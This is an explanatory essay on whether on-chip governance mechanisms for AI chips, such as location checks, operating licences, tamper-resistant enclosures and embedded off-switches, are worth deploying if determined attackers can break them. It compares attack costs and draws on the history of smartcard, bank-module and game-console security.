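# Whether Hardware Governance of AI Chips Must Be Unbreakable to Be Worth Deploying

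## Controls built into AI chips, and the two views of breakable ones

An on-chip control is a function of an AI chip, or of the sealed housing around it, that reports, limits or disables the chip's use. Many papers call this a "hardware-enabled mechanism". A regulator could use such controls to learn roughly where a chip is, check what software it is running, or make it stop working when a permission expires. Governments could use them to enforce export controls, the rules by which the United States keeps its most advanced AI chips from China and some other countries, or to check that the parties to a future agreement on AI are complying with it. But anyone who holds a chip can attack its control, and a rich state can use its own laboratories to do so. Policy researchers and engineers disagree about whether a control is still worth building if somebody will be able to defeat it.

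Chips attract interest because each one is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, while the data and algorithms an AI developer also needs can be copied and sent across borders at almost no cost. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) adds that large training runs draw a conspicuous amount of power and that regulators can count the operations a run performs.

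Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies essential manufacturing machines. A handful of governments could therefore require a control on every new frontier AI chip, and the rule would affect few other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023.

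The chips are also expensive, and a developer needs a great many of them working together. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a typical frontier training cluster has more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the largest data centres then under construction cost billions of dollars each. Smuggling a few dozen chips across a border therefore does not give anyone the means to train a frontier model. Because each chip is so expensive, the extra circuits and testing for a control would probably add only a small percentage to its cost. However, Ansari warns that better algorithms, and methods for spreading one training run over distant sites, steadily reduce what a regulator gains by watching large clusters.

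### Location verification and attestation

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually from how long it takes to answer trusted servers. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, the regulator sets up "landmark" servers in known places. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one of them over the internet, and the server sends it a challenge, a piece of data the chip could not have predicted. The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number that no other chip has, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time shows how far away it can be at most.

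The speed of light sets that upper limit. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so an answer after *t* milliseconds puts the chip no more than 150 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought chips and there is a landmark in Singapore. An answer after 5 milliseconds places the chip within 750 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and no answer from there could arrive in under 13 milliseconds. The company has therefore shown that its chip is not in China without revealing its exact address or what it uses the chip for. An answer after 40 milliseconds would not rule out China, because the limit is then 6,000 kilometres; the chip might be there, or it might be in Malaysia with a poor connection. Using several landmarks narrows the region, since the chip must lie where all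 their circles overlap, but congestion and indirect cable routes make the result less precise in practice.

Ansari reports an estimate that the scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, with a few dozen landmarks. But it depends entirely on the chip's private key staying secret. An owner who extracted the key could load it into another device in the permitted country, and that device would answer the landmarks while the real chip ran somewhere else.

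Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, workload or firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), which another party can check. As Ansari describes the process on the H100, Nvidia first fuses secret keys into the silicon at the factory. When the chip starts, a function called secure boot checks that the firmware carries a valid signature. The chip then produces a signed report on its state, and a trusted execution environment in the computer's main processor verifies it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area that isolates code and data so that other software on the machine, and in principle even the machine's owner, cannot read or change them.

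A report of this kind can show an outsider that a chip is genuine and that nobody has swapped its firmware. Researchers hope that chips will also be able to produce proof of the work they do. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computation, or that a given safety test took place, without handing over the model or its data. Ansari thinks this still needs research, at least in a form strong enough for regulators, but he expects software-based location checks in the near term. Both functions only supply information, which a government, a manufacturer or the chip's own firmware may then act on.

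### The operating licence

To stop a chip remotely, a regulator needs an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed a version called offline licensing in a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle describes technical solutions for exempting chips from two categories of US export control. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper is meant to cover the policy goals that such mechanisms can support, the threats and attacks they face, and the protections against those attacks.

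The scheme has three parts: a meter, a licence and a throttle. The meter measures how much the chip is used, which could be counted in hours, energy, multiplications or data sent to memory. Modern chips already track many of these quantities. The licence is a small file that grants a set amount of use. The throttle is the circuit or firmware that slows the chip when the allowance runs out. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence has expired under the RAND scheme falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. The scheme is "offline" in that the chip reads and checks the licence itself, without a constant connection to the regulator.

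O'Gara and colleagues describe defences against several obvious ways to cheat a licensing system. To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each licence with a private key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to produce signatures and is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. To prevent an owner from using the same licence twice, each licence carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted. Each licence also names the single device it is for, so an owner cannot buy one licence for a thousand chips. These measures protect the licence file, but an owner may still try to tamper with the meter or the throttle, including while the power is off.

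If chips without valid licences run at 1 percent of full speed, a cluster of 100,000 does the work of 1,000 licensed chips. A training run that would have taken 90 days then takes 9,000 days, or nearly 25 years. If the owner frees 5,000 of the chips, the cluster does the work of 5,950 (5,000 at full speed and 95,000 at one hundredth), and the run takes a little over four years. For a frontier developer, the licence is still mostly effective, even though the owner has broken it on 5,000 chips.

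The licence issuer decides what a renewal depends on, which might be a recent location check, a clean attestation report, or proof that the chip still belongs to the buyer named in the export papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the idea furthest by making the licence a renewable budget of computation. Governments or an international body could then pause the largest AI projects by refusing renewals, even after the hardware is installed. Smaller budgets give the issuer more control but require owners to renew more often.

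Firmware would be the quickest way to introduce licences. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), existing AI chips could support a minimal version within a year if they have some fairly common security features. Hardware enforcement is more robust but would take longer to develop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary hardware security.

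### Protection against tampering, and what today's chips have

A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter or read out by physical or software attack. A bank safe, for example, stops most burglars, but not one with the right drill and enough time. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, like the torn foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding device erases its secrets or disables itself when it senses an attack. Similarly, some cases for carrying cash spray ink over the banknotes if a thief forces the lid. A chip could respond by wiping the keys it needs to start or by blowing tiny fuses in its silicon. Some commercial security modules, the hardened boxes that store cryptographic keys, already delete their keys when they detect tampering.

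Engineers also speak of "tamper-proof" hardware, which O'Gara and colleagues define as hardware whose protection no relevant attacker can defeat with the skills and money that attacker has. Hardware can meet that standard against a smuggling ring and fail it against an intelligence service. Whether hardware is "unbreakable" also depends on the attacker, even when no attacker is named.

Many of the parts for on-chip controls are already in use. CNAS's later working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), lists several similar controls, including the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications, Google's checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and the security modules that video games use to prevent cheating. Intel sells processors with extra functions that customers can unlock by buying a licence. On Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, Ansari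 and O'Gara and colleagues find factory-fused keys, secure boot, attestation, a trusted execution environment, encryption of the traffic to the main processor, and counters for operations, data transfers and power. CNAS found in January 2024 that AI chips had some but not all of the components of its proposed design, which centres on a hardened security module that blocks the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence.

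Manufacturers built these features for cloud data centres, where many customers share the same machines and a customer wants assurance that neither other tenants nor the provider's staff can read its model. Everyone involved wants the protection to work, and the provider has no reason to physically probe its own chips. An export control or a treaty, by contrast, has to withstand the chip's owner, who has physical access, tools and unlimited time. Ansari quotes the RAND authors' judgement that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The counters have a further weakness, since Nvidia meant them for finding faults and owners can reach them through firmware. An engineer who wants to turn such parts into a control therefore already has most of the logic but must still design most of the physical protection.

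### The two views

On one view, a control that a determined attacker can break is still worth having because it makes evasion more expensive, slows evaders down, and gives investigators more chances to catch them. A great power's ability to defeat the control is no reason to forgo using it against smugglers. Ansari argues that protection against firms and criminal groups need only make evasion cost more than compliance. Against a state, he writes, it need only ensure that an attack on the state's own chips leaves evidence, and he compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. CNAS likewise recommends starting with imperfect versions. Exporters could first put firmware licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion to prohibited users or countries. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and might suffice wherever inspectors can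 visit occasionally.

On the opposing view, a state that can break a control will be tempted to break it when an advantage in AI matters most. Until then the control seems to work, because nobody powerful has a strong enough reason to defeat it. Meanwhile the state secretly studies the chips and finds a way through. Other countries come to rely on the control, so they sell chips they would otherwise have withheld, or hold back their own projects because they believe everyone else is doing the same. When the state then frees all its chips at once, the countries that trusted the control are worse off than if they had never had it. O'Gara and colleagues do not make this whole argument, but they supply its main premise, which is that secret evasion could bring large economic or military advantages, so the motive to attack will be strong and the protection may need to be unusually reliable. Ansari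 himself concedes that policies which ignore determined attackers can create a false sense of security and delay something better.

The two sides often have different attackers in mind. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work to describe them. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care who finds out. The argument for breakable controls is strongest when the attacker is a cloud company with a reputation to lose. Opponents are concerned with a government that has decided to act and would hardly be deterred by the prospect of being caught.

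### Worth deploying, compared with what?

Whether a control is worth deploying also depends on what would happen without it. In an invented example, a country under an export ban obtains 10,000 smuggled chips. In one case, the chips carry operating licences, and the smugglers break the licences on 2,000 chips while the rest fall to 1 percent of their performance. In the other, the exporting government trusts the licences enough to sell the country another 50,000 chips openly.

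| Policy | Chips in the country | Computing power there, in chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no on-chip control | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ban plus a breakable licence | 10,000 | 2,080 |
| Ban plus a perfect licence | 10,000 | 100 |
| Open sales, seller withdraws the licences, and they hold | 60,000 | 600 |
| Open sales, seller withdraws the licences, and the state has broken them all | 60,000 | 60,000 |

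Compared with having no control, the breakable licence removes almost four fifths of the smuggled computing power, though it still leaves about twenty times as much as a perfect licence would. No perfect licence is available, so engineers can use the second comparison to see how much protection is still missing, but a government can't use it to decide whether to go ahead. Sceptics worry about the last row, where the licence is no weaker in design but the seller has let it replace the ban, so its failure does far more harm.

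Without on-chip controls, smugglers can get AI chips past US export restrictions. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Once chips have left the US, American exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who has them. Even a modest location check would improve on that. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export.

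Governments can also ban exports outright, decide case by case, or loosen export rules for safer chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the United States has moved some way towards case-by-case decisions for chips just below the frontier. An exporter must certify, among other things, that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes phasing in the technical requirements for looser rules, because location checks can use functions that advanced chips already have, while other mechanisms may need years of research. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that controls built into chips could soon replace a ban on exports to adversaries, because the confidence required might be extremely high. They think it more feasible that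 such controls could spare third countries from new restrictions.

The comparison should also include the burden that the control places on honest owners. Sealed housings make repairs and cooling harder, and a tamper-responding chip can react to a fault as if it were an attack. If that happened to one chip in 10,000 each day, a cluster of 100,000 would lose ten chips a day to false alarms.

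## What an attack costs: one chip at a time or every chip at once

In the invented example of 10,000 smuggled chips, the smugglers broke the licences on 2,000 and left the rest throttled. Whether real smugglers would stop there depends on the cost of breaking the licence on one more chip.

An attacker must repeat a per-chip attack on every chip. If a technician has to open a chip's housing and alter its circuits, the thousandth chip takes nearly as much work as the tenth. A product-wide break, once found, works on every chip of a model with little extra work per chip. People call a control "breakable" in both cases, although a per-chip attack might free a few dozen chips a year, while a product-wide break might free a whole country's stock.

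Most attacks belong to one of four types. A firmware flaw found on one chip usually works on every chip of the model, because they can all run the same firmware. A stolen signing key lets the thief forge licences or firmware that every chip will accept. Physical alteration normally removes the controls from only the altered chip. A compromised factory builds a weakness into chips as it makes them, so compromising each additional chip costs the attacker nothing extra.

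*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes judging hardware governance by whether it makes evasion meaningfully more costly and complex than it would be without such governance. Applying that test requires estimating the cost of evasion, which depends on how many chips the evader wants to free from the controls.

### The cost per chip

An attacker pays some costs once and others for every chip. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the research: the laboratory, the specialists and the chips they destroy while learning. Let *N* be the number of chips the attacker then works on, and *v* the handling cost of each one in labour and machine time. Some chips will not survive, so let *L* be the share that the attack ruins and *P* the price of a chip. Then

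cost per chip = *F*/*N* + *v* + *L* × *P*

Suppose the research costs $50 million, handling costs $2,000 a chip, the technicians ruin 10 percent of the chips, and a chip costs $30,000. Ruined chips add $3,000 to the cost of each chip attacked. An evader with 1,000 chips pays $50,000 a chip for the research, which brings the total to $55,000, nearly twice the price of the chip. An evader with 100,000 chips pays only $500 a chip for the research and $5,500 in all, less than a fifth of the price. For an evader with 2,000 chips, freeing a chip costs as much as buying one.

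The next table compares that attack with two others, also using invented figures. In the manual attack, the research costs only $1 million, but handling costs $20,000 a chip and destroys half the chips. In the firmware attack, finding a flaw costs $5 million, and the work on each chip then costs $50 and destroys none of them.

| Chips attacked | High fixed cost | High per-chip cost | Firmware flaw |
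|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $505,000 | $45,000 | $50,050 |
| 1,000 | $55,000 | $36,000 | $5,050 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $35,100 | $550 |
| 100,000 | $5,500 | $35,010 | $100 |

A high fixed cost stops small evaders but does little to stop large ones. A high per-chip cost burdens both. The manual attack, for example, costs at least $35,000 per chip, however many chips are attacked. The table understates this burden because it divides the expense over all the chips attacked, including the ruined ones. The cost per chip that still works afterwards is about $70,000.

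Designers can raise the different parts of the cost separately. Keeping the details of a defence secret mostly raises *F*. Giving every chip its own keys raises *v*, because the attacker has to repeat part of the work for each chip. A tamper-responding housing that disables the chip raises *L*. Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that hardware security relies heavily on secrecy, and that little public information exists about the defences of the most highly certified devices. Secrecy is the least useful of these protections against a state with 100,000 chips, because the state has to uncover the secret only once.

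A high fixed cost also stops small evaders only as long as whoever paid it keeps the result private. Petrie and Aarne expect that companies trying to evade domestic rules might buy information about firmware flaws. A smuggler with 100 chips could then split the cost of the research with the other buyers. A state that found a flaw would have some reason to keep it secret, since wide use would alert the manufacturer.

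An evader that cannot legally buy a chip may value a working one at far more than its $30,000 price. If it values one at $60,000, the attack with the high fixed cost becomes worthwhile at about 900 chips. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly argues that actors weigh the value of a dangerous AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so a falling cost gives more of them a reason to try.

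### Licences enforced by firmware

An evader will use the cheapest attack available, so a stronger housing adds no protection while the firmware has a flaw that anyone can exploit. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. In the paper's minimal licensing scheme, the chip counts its clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work, and halts when it reaches the number its licence allows.

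Besides secure boot, the scheme needs a way to block old, properly signed firmware that predates the licences, so the chip stores the lowest version number it may load, and an update can only raise that number. But if version 7 has a flaw and the manufacturer repairs it in version 8, an owner who never installs version 8 can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release, and proof from the chip that its owner has installed the repair.

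No new hardware protects a firmware licence, so an owner with the right tools can also attack the chip physically. Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. The licence may therefore be expensive to defeat physically but very cheap to defeat through a software flaw, and nobody knows in advance whether a usable flaw exists.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also favours firmware controls, concedes that they are not meant to be perfectly secure and presents them as a way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. But the same expected number can describe very different situations. Suppose a country has 10,000 smuggled chips. If its technicians can disable the controls on one in ten by hand, it gets 1,000 working chips. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that somebody finds a way to disable the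 controls on every chip, the expected number is also 1,000, but the country will have either none or all 10,000. An export official might accept both situations, but a government that fears a rival's sudden advance should worry much more about the second.

### A single security module

The usual hardware alternative puts the control in one hardened part, such as the security module that CNAS sketched. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor" that sits inside a secure, tamper-detecting enclosure and checks the chip's activity against agreed rules. A small dedicated processor is simpler than a whole AI chip, so outsiders can examine it more thoroughly for flaws. Ansari points out that engineers can also concentrate physical defences around it, but that it becomes a single point of failure.

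An attacker with physical access therefore faces one obstacle on each chip. A tamper-responding enclosure can make that obstacle very hard to overcome, for instance by sending a destructive voltage through the chip when sensors in its walls detect a breach. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past. They also think that states can probably compromise them, and that the cost of compromising each further device is hard to estimate. Nobody outside the laboratories concerned therefore has good values for *v* and *L*, the two figures in the formula that matter most against an attacker with 100,000 chips.

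The best existing enclosures also protect devices much less demanding than an AI accelerator. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast connections between chips as difficulties, because both heat and data have to cross the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no line of sight to the chip, or carrying heat out through a liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger.

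Enclosing a whole tray or rack would be quicker, since the enclosure would not have to fit each chip closely. But an attacker who opens it gains every chip inside. If defeating the enclosure of a 72-chip rack costs $144,000, the handling cost is only $2,000 a chip. The expected loss per chip does not fall in the same way, because if the enclosure destroys its contents when an attack fails, the attacker loses all 72 chips, worth more than $2 million at the illustrative price.

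Even a well-protected enclosure can depend on a secret that all the chips share. In one of Petrie and Aarne's options, the enclosure wall supplies a key computed from tiny physical irregularities that differ between devices. Breaking the wall destroys the key, and the chip can then no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. However, the firmware is the same on every chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need only one usable copy to unlock all its devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could supply it. The attacker would still have to open every enclosure, but it would no longer matter if that destroyed the key.

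### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to raise the cost of attacking each chip by spreading the control over the whole chip. The design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work. Each block checks licences separately and controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

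When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer, which signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature with a public key permanently wired into its circuits, then adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its share of the chip's work. An old licence won't work because the block will have generated a new random number. The chip needs permission to keep running because an "off" signal might not reach a chip in a hidden, shielded building.

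Petrie argues that an attacker has to defeat every security block on a chip, whereas in most of computer security a single success is enough. Bypassing one block gains the attacker almost nothing, because the others still withhold operations that the chip needs. Cutting a block out does not help either, because the chip then loses the operation that block performs. Designers could put the transistors that check the licence right beside those that do the useful work, so that any attempt to alter a block risks damaging the chip. The newest AI chips also have features too small for most common circuit-editing tools.

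A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, and an attacker's technique works on 99.9 percent of them but ruins the chip if it fails on any. The chance of succeeding on all 10,000 is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99 percent reliability, about 37 percent of chips survive. The attacker needs 99.999 percent to bring losses down to the 10 percent assumed earlier. Handling costs would also rise. If each block took one minute of machine time, a chip would take a week, and freeing 100,000 chips in a year would require about 1,900 machines running continuously.

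This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the attacker must defeat every block. Petrie also assumes the latter in the introduction, but in the design section defeating a majority is enough. If the attack works on each block 99.99 percent of the time, an attacker who needed to defeat only half the blocks would lose 39 percent of the chips instead of 63 percent. An attacker might also arrange the work so that it uses only paths no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks control every path.

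The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of the chip. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against electrical interference and leaks of secret information. The blocks in the main design have no secret to leak, because they hold only a public key. Protection against interference would still need space, but even if each block grew tenfold, 10,000 of them would take up about 5 percent of the chip, and a designer could use fewer. Ansari's more serious objection is that the blocks lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie lists a secure enclosure as a possible addition.

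Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. The main attacker the paper considers is a secret non-governmental project with a budget of around $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. If it spent its whole budget to free 10,000 chips, it would pay $100,000 per chip. The paper's more ambitious test is a state that openly attacks its own chips. Petrie does not estimate what either attacker would have to spend. Ansari still lists off-switches among the mechanisms that need research and development.

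Petrie acknowledges several weaknesses. Hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. The leading chip designers would have to help, and thousands of extra blocks could complicate their layouts. A fault in the blocks could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip. Outsiders would trust the system only after examining its design, its manufacture and how it receives its keys. The blocks must also send out their random numbers, which could worry operators of data centres that deliberately have no outside connection. Petrie estimates that the blocks would send about 10 kilobytes of data, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would send 160 kilobytes.

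### Stolen keys and shared flaws

Thousands of blocks offer no protection against a mistake that all of them share. If every block chooses its random numbers badly in the same way, an attacker who solves the problem once can use the answer 10,000 times on each chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on a chip. Some blocks could keep a permanent count of used licences instead of generating random numbers, and others could share a secret key with the licence issuer. A further type would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits, and the issuer would reveal a few of them in each licence. This type would weaken with use, and Petrie estimates that after five years it would resist guessing for about one more year.

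A thief who obtains the issuer's private key can sign valid licences and does not need to attack the blocks. The simpler firmware scheme has the same weakness, because a thief with the manufacturer's key can make altered firmware look official. An employee could also hide a weakness in the official firmware without stealing a key. Once an attacker has the key, unlocking another chip costs almost nothing and does not damage it.

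Both of Petrie's papers recommend that several independent parties sign each licence, so that stealing one party's key is not enough to forge one. The 2024 paper mentions a rule requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. The off-switch paper also proposes different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5 percent of the chips instead of all of them. But if the issuer kept all 20 keys in the same vault, a thief who got into it could still unlock every chip.

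### Compromised factories

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on a product before it reaches its owner, during design, manufacture, packaging or delivery. Ansari considers it a more serious threat than physical attacks on finished chips when the attacker is a state, because a backdoor inserted at the factory ends up in every chip in a production run. The fixed cost may be enormous, since the attacker needs insiders or a hold over a supplier, but each altered chip then costs no more to make than an unaltered one.

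Defenders have many places to watch, because companies other than TSMC supply the memory, network cards and boards around the AI chip. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), which deals mainly with small internet-connected devices, warns that outsourced manufacturing and packaging create several openings and that altered components remain hard to detect. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, a factory worker could divert some of the chips before it is attached, without altering anything. Petrie and Aarne therefore see an advantage in placing it on the AI chip itself, where the same manufacturing pattern produces both.

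Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of them with the approved design. Sampling works well when alterations are common. If a factory has altered 1 percent of its chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Destroying those 300 chips would cost about $9 million at the illustrative price, which is small compared with the value of a large order. An attacker who wants a product-wide break would want the factory to alter most of its chips, and almost any sample would then include an altered one, though inspectors would still have to recognise the change among 80 billion transistors.

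Comparing a chip with its approved design will not reveal a weakness in the design itself. Petrie and Aarne worry about this under a treaty, because the states the system is meant to check may help design and build it. A state might argue for an enclosure that happens to be vulnerable to one kind of laser, or for a component that leaks signals under unusual conditions. Petrie and Aarne say such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out with confidence.

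Their partial remedies are to publish the design of the guarantee processor and to fit each chip with three of them from different manufacturers. The chip would act on a decision only when at least two agreed, so a state that had corrupted one factory could not lift the chips' restrictions through that factory alone. With three processors, though, corrupting any one of them might be enough to sabotage the chip's work.

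### Do physical attacks by states scale?

Ansari writes that the physical attacks available to states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for them. This is sound for a chip with thousands of well-made security blocks, if engineers can build one, but much less certain for a chip with one module. If a state spent $50 million on research and $20,000 on each chip, and ruined 10 percent of them, freeing 100,000 chips would cost $23,500 each, or $2.35 billion in total. That is less than the $3 billion the chips would cost to buy, and a government that believed AI would decide its security could find the money. At $1 million a chip, the total would be $100 billion, and Ansari would probably be right. He gives no figure that would show which case is closer to the truth.

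Petrie and Aarne are more open to the possibility of large-scale attacks. They imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty, has thousands of experts look for flaws, and then sets up a systematic process for disabling the controls. They write that how many chips the state could alter this way depends on how often each alteration succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. A state can improve all of these with practice. The first hundred chips might need the country's best engineers, while later ones might need only trained technicians and purpose-built machines.

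Some of the attacks available to a state plainly do scale. Its spies can steal a signing key, and its agents can corrupt a supplier, without anyone opening thousands of chips. Ansari accepts the point about suppliers, so his claim that attacks "do not scale" covers only physical attacks on finished chips. Even that narrower claim has an exception when every chip holds the same secret, because a laboratory can work for a year and ruin hundreds of chips to extract the secret once, then use it on all the rest. Petrie's rule is therefore to give each block that must store a secret a different one, so that reading one does not unlock the others.

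## How long tamper protection has held in other devices

No state is known to have attacked a mandated control on AI chips, so nobody can use past attacks to estimate the values in the cost formula. The nearest evidence comes from bank cards, television decoders, game consoles and military equipment, whose makers have long had to protect a chip from the person holding it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, studied such devices for decades. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) warned in *Tamper Resistance* against trusting the protection then on sale, and Anderson updated the history in a textbook chapter with the same title (2020).

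Both works use IBM's scale of attackers, which runs from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organisations. The table lists some of the devices they cover. The figures for the Dallas processor come from Anderson and Kuhn, and the rest come from Anderson.

| Device | What it took to break the protection | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper encryption chip, 1993 | Almost no time after launch | Encryption without the intended government access |
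| Dallas security processor, 1996 | Under three months and about $300 of equipment, plus a PC | All the secrets of some pay-television systems |
| PlayStation 2 accessory check, 2000 | Several years and millions of dollars | The ability to make rival accessories |
| IBM 4758 bank module, 2000–2005 | No physical break, but flaws in its software | Customers' PINs or the bank's keys |
| Smartcards, around 2007 | About a year and over $1 million, with no certainty of success | One account, or a whole service if the cards shared a key |
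| iPhone 5c, 2016 | About five months | The contents of one phone at a time |

A European signals agency had called the Dallas processors the most secure on general sale. Kuhn defeated one in a student laboratory, which puts the attack in IBM's lowest class. Every Dallas chip had its own key, so the attack had to be repeated for each chip, but cheap, reusable equipment made that fairly easy.

### Smartcards and pay television

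Early smartcards had little physical protection. Industry executives told Anderson that, until about 1995, none of their customers would pay for serious security. While the cards only identified telephone subscribers, few people had a reason to attack them, because someone who broke their own card could only charge calls to their own account.

Satellite television gave people a reason to break smartcards. In 1993 a British broadcaster encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been receiving for years, and viewers in Germany had no legal way to buy it. Engineering students began looking for weaknesses in the cards that decrypted the signal. Ireland and Canada had no law against selling forged cards, so pirates there could trade openly. Many broadcasters had put the same secret key in every card, so a pirate who broke one could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. A thief who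 breaks a bank card, by contrast, can steal only from that card's account.

Pay television survived even though pirates copied new cards within months. In mid-1995, forged cards were costing Britain's main satellite broadcaster only about 5 percent of its revenue. Anderson thinks more complex cards helped cut such losses, but that much of the improvement came from legal action and from coordinating technical and legal measures. This is good evidence that a breakable control can be worth having, but weaker evidence about states, because a broadcaster can absorb a 5 percent loss of revenue and take the pirates to court.

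The cost of an attack has also risen and fallen. In the late 1990s attackers broke every kind of smartcard. The television and banking industries then improved their defences, raising the cost to the 2007 estimate in the table. By 2019 Anderson believed attackers were catching up again, and expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps a few thousand. One type of laboratory machine useful in attacks cost several million dollars in 1996, but attackers can now rent time on one for about $100 an hour.

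In 2001 Anderson advised the chip company Actel on a product with defences against the attacks its designers knew about. About eight years later a Cambridge colleague read out the product's keys with a technique that nobody had used against a cryptographic chip until 2008. An AI chip that has to enforce an agreement for ten years will also face attacks that its designers could not have tested for.

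### Bank modules and military keys

The most encouraging case for defenders is the IBM 4758, a hardened box in which banks kept the keys that protect customers' PINs. It was the first commercial product to pass the US government's highest test of tamper resistance. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But the government certificate covered only the hardware, and they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the connected computer could use those flaws to extract PINs or keys.

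Anderson similarly concludes that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known physical attack, and fail only when people run insecure software on them or connect them to insecure devices. This supports Petrie and Aarne's view that the best enclosures are very hard to get past, and Petrie's decision to deal with firmware flaws first.

Few products are that good. Anderson writes that an attacker with a Swiss army knife can sometimes defeat a module certified one level lower, and that many buyers do not know how wide the gap is. Strong protection can also disable a module that nobody has attacked. A module that destroys its keys when it gets too cold may not survive ordinary air freight, since an aircraft hold can reach −40°C. Anderson's group bought several on eBay that did not work when they arrived.

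Banks have managed with weaker security modules because they kept them in supervised computer rooms and watched the engineers who serviced them. In one module that Anderson and Kuhn describe, an engineer could have disabled the tamper protection on one visit and extracted the keys on the next. A state that has hidden its AI chips in a military data centre will not let the regulator supervise them.

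Armed forces assume that the enemy will obtain some of their equipment. After the Walker family had sold the US Navy's cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for over 20 years, engineers set out to reduce the "street value" of stolen keys to zero. The secure telephones that the US government used from 1987 to 2009 stayed useful because each theft gained the thief so little. To impersonate a user, a thief needed both that user's plug-in key and a telephone, and could do so only until someone reported the loss.

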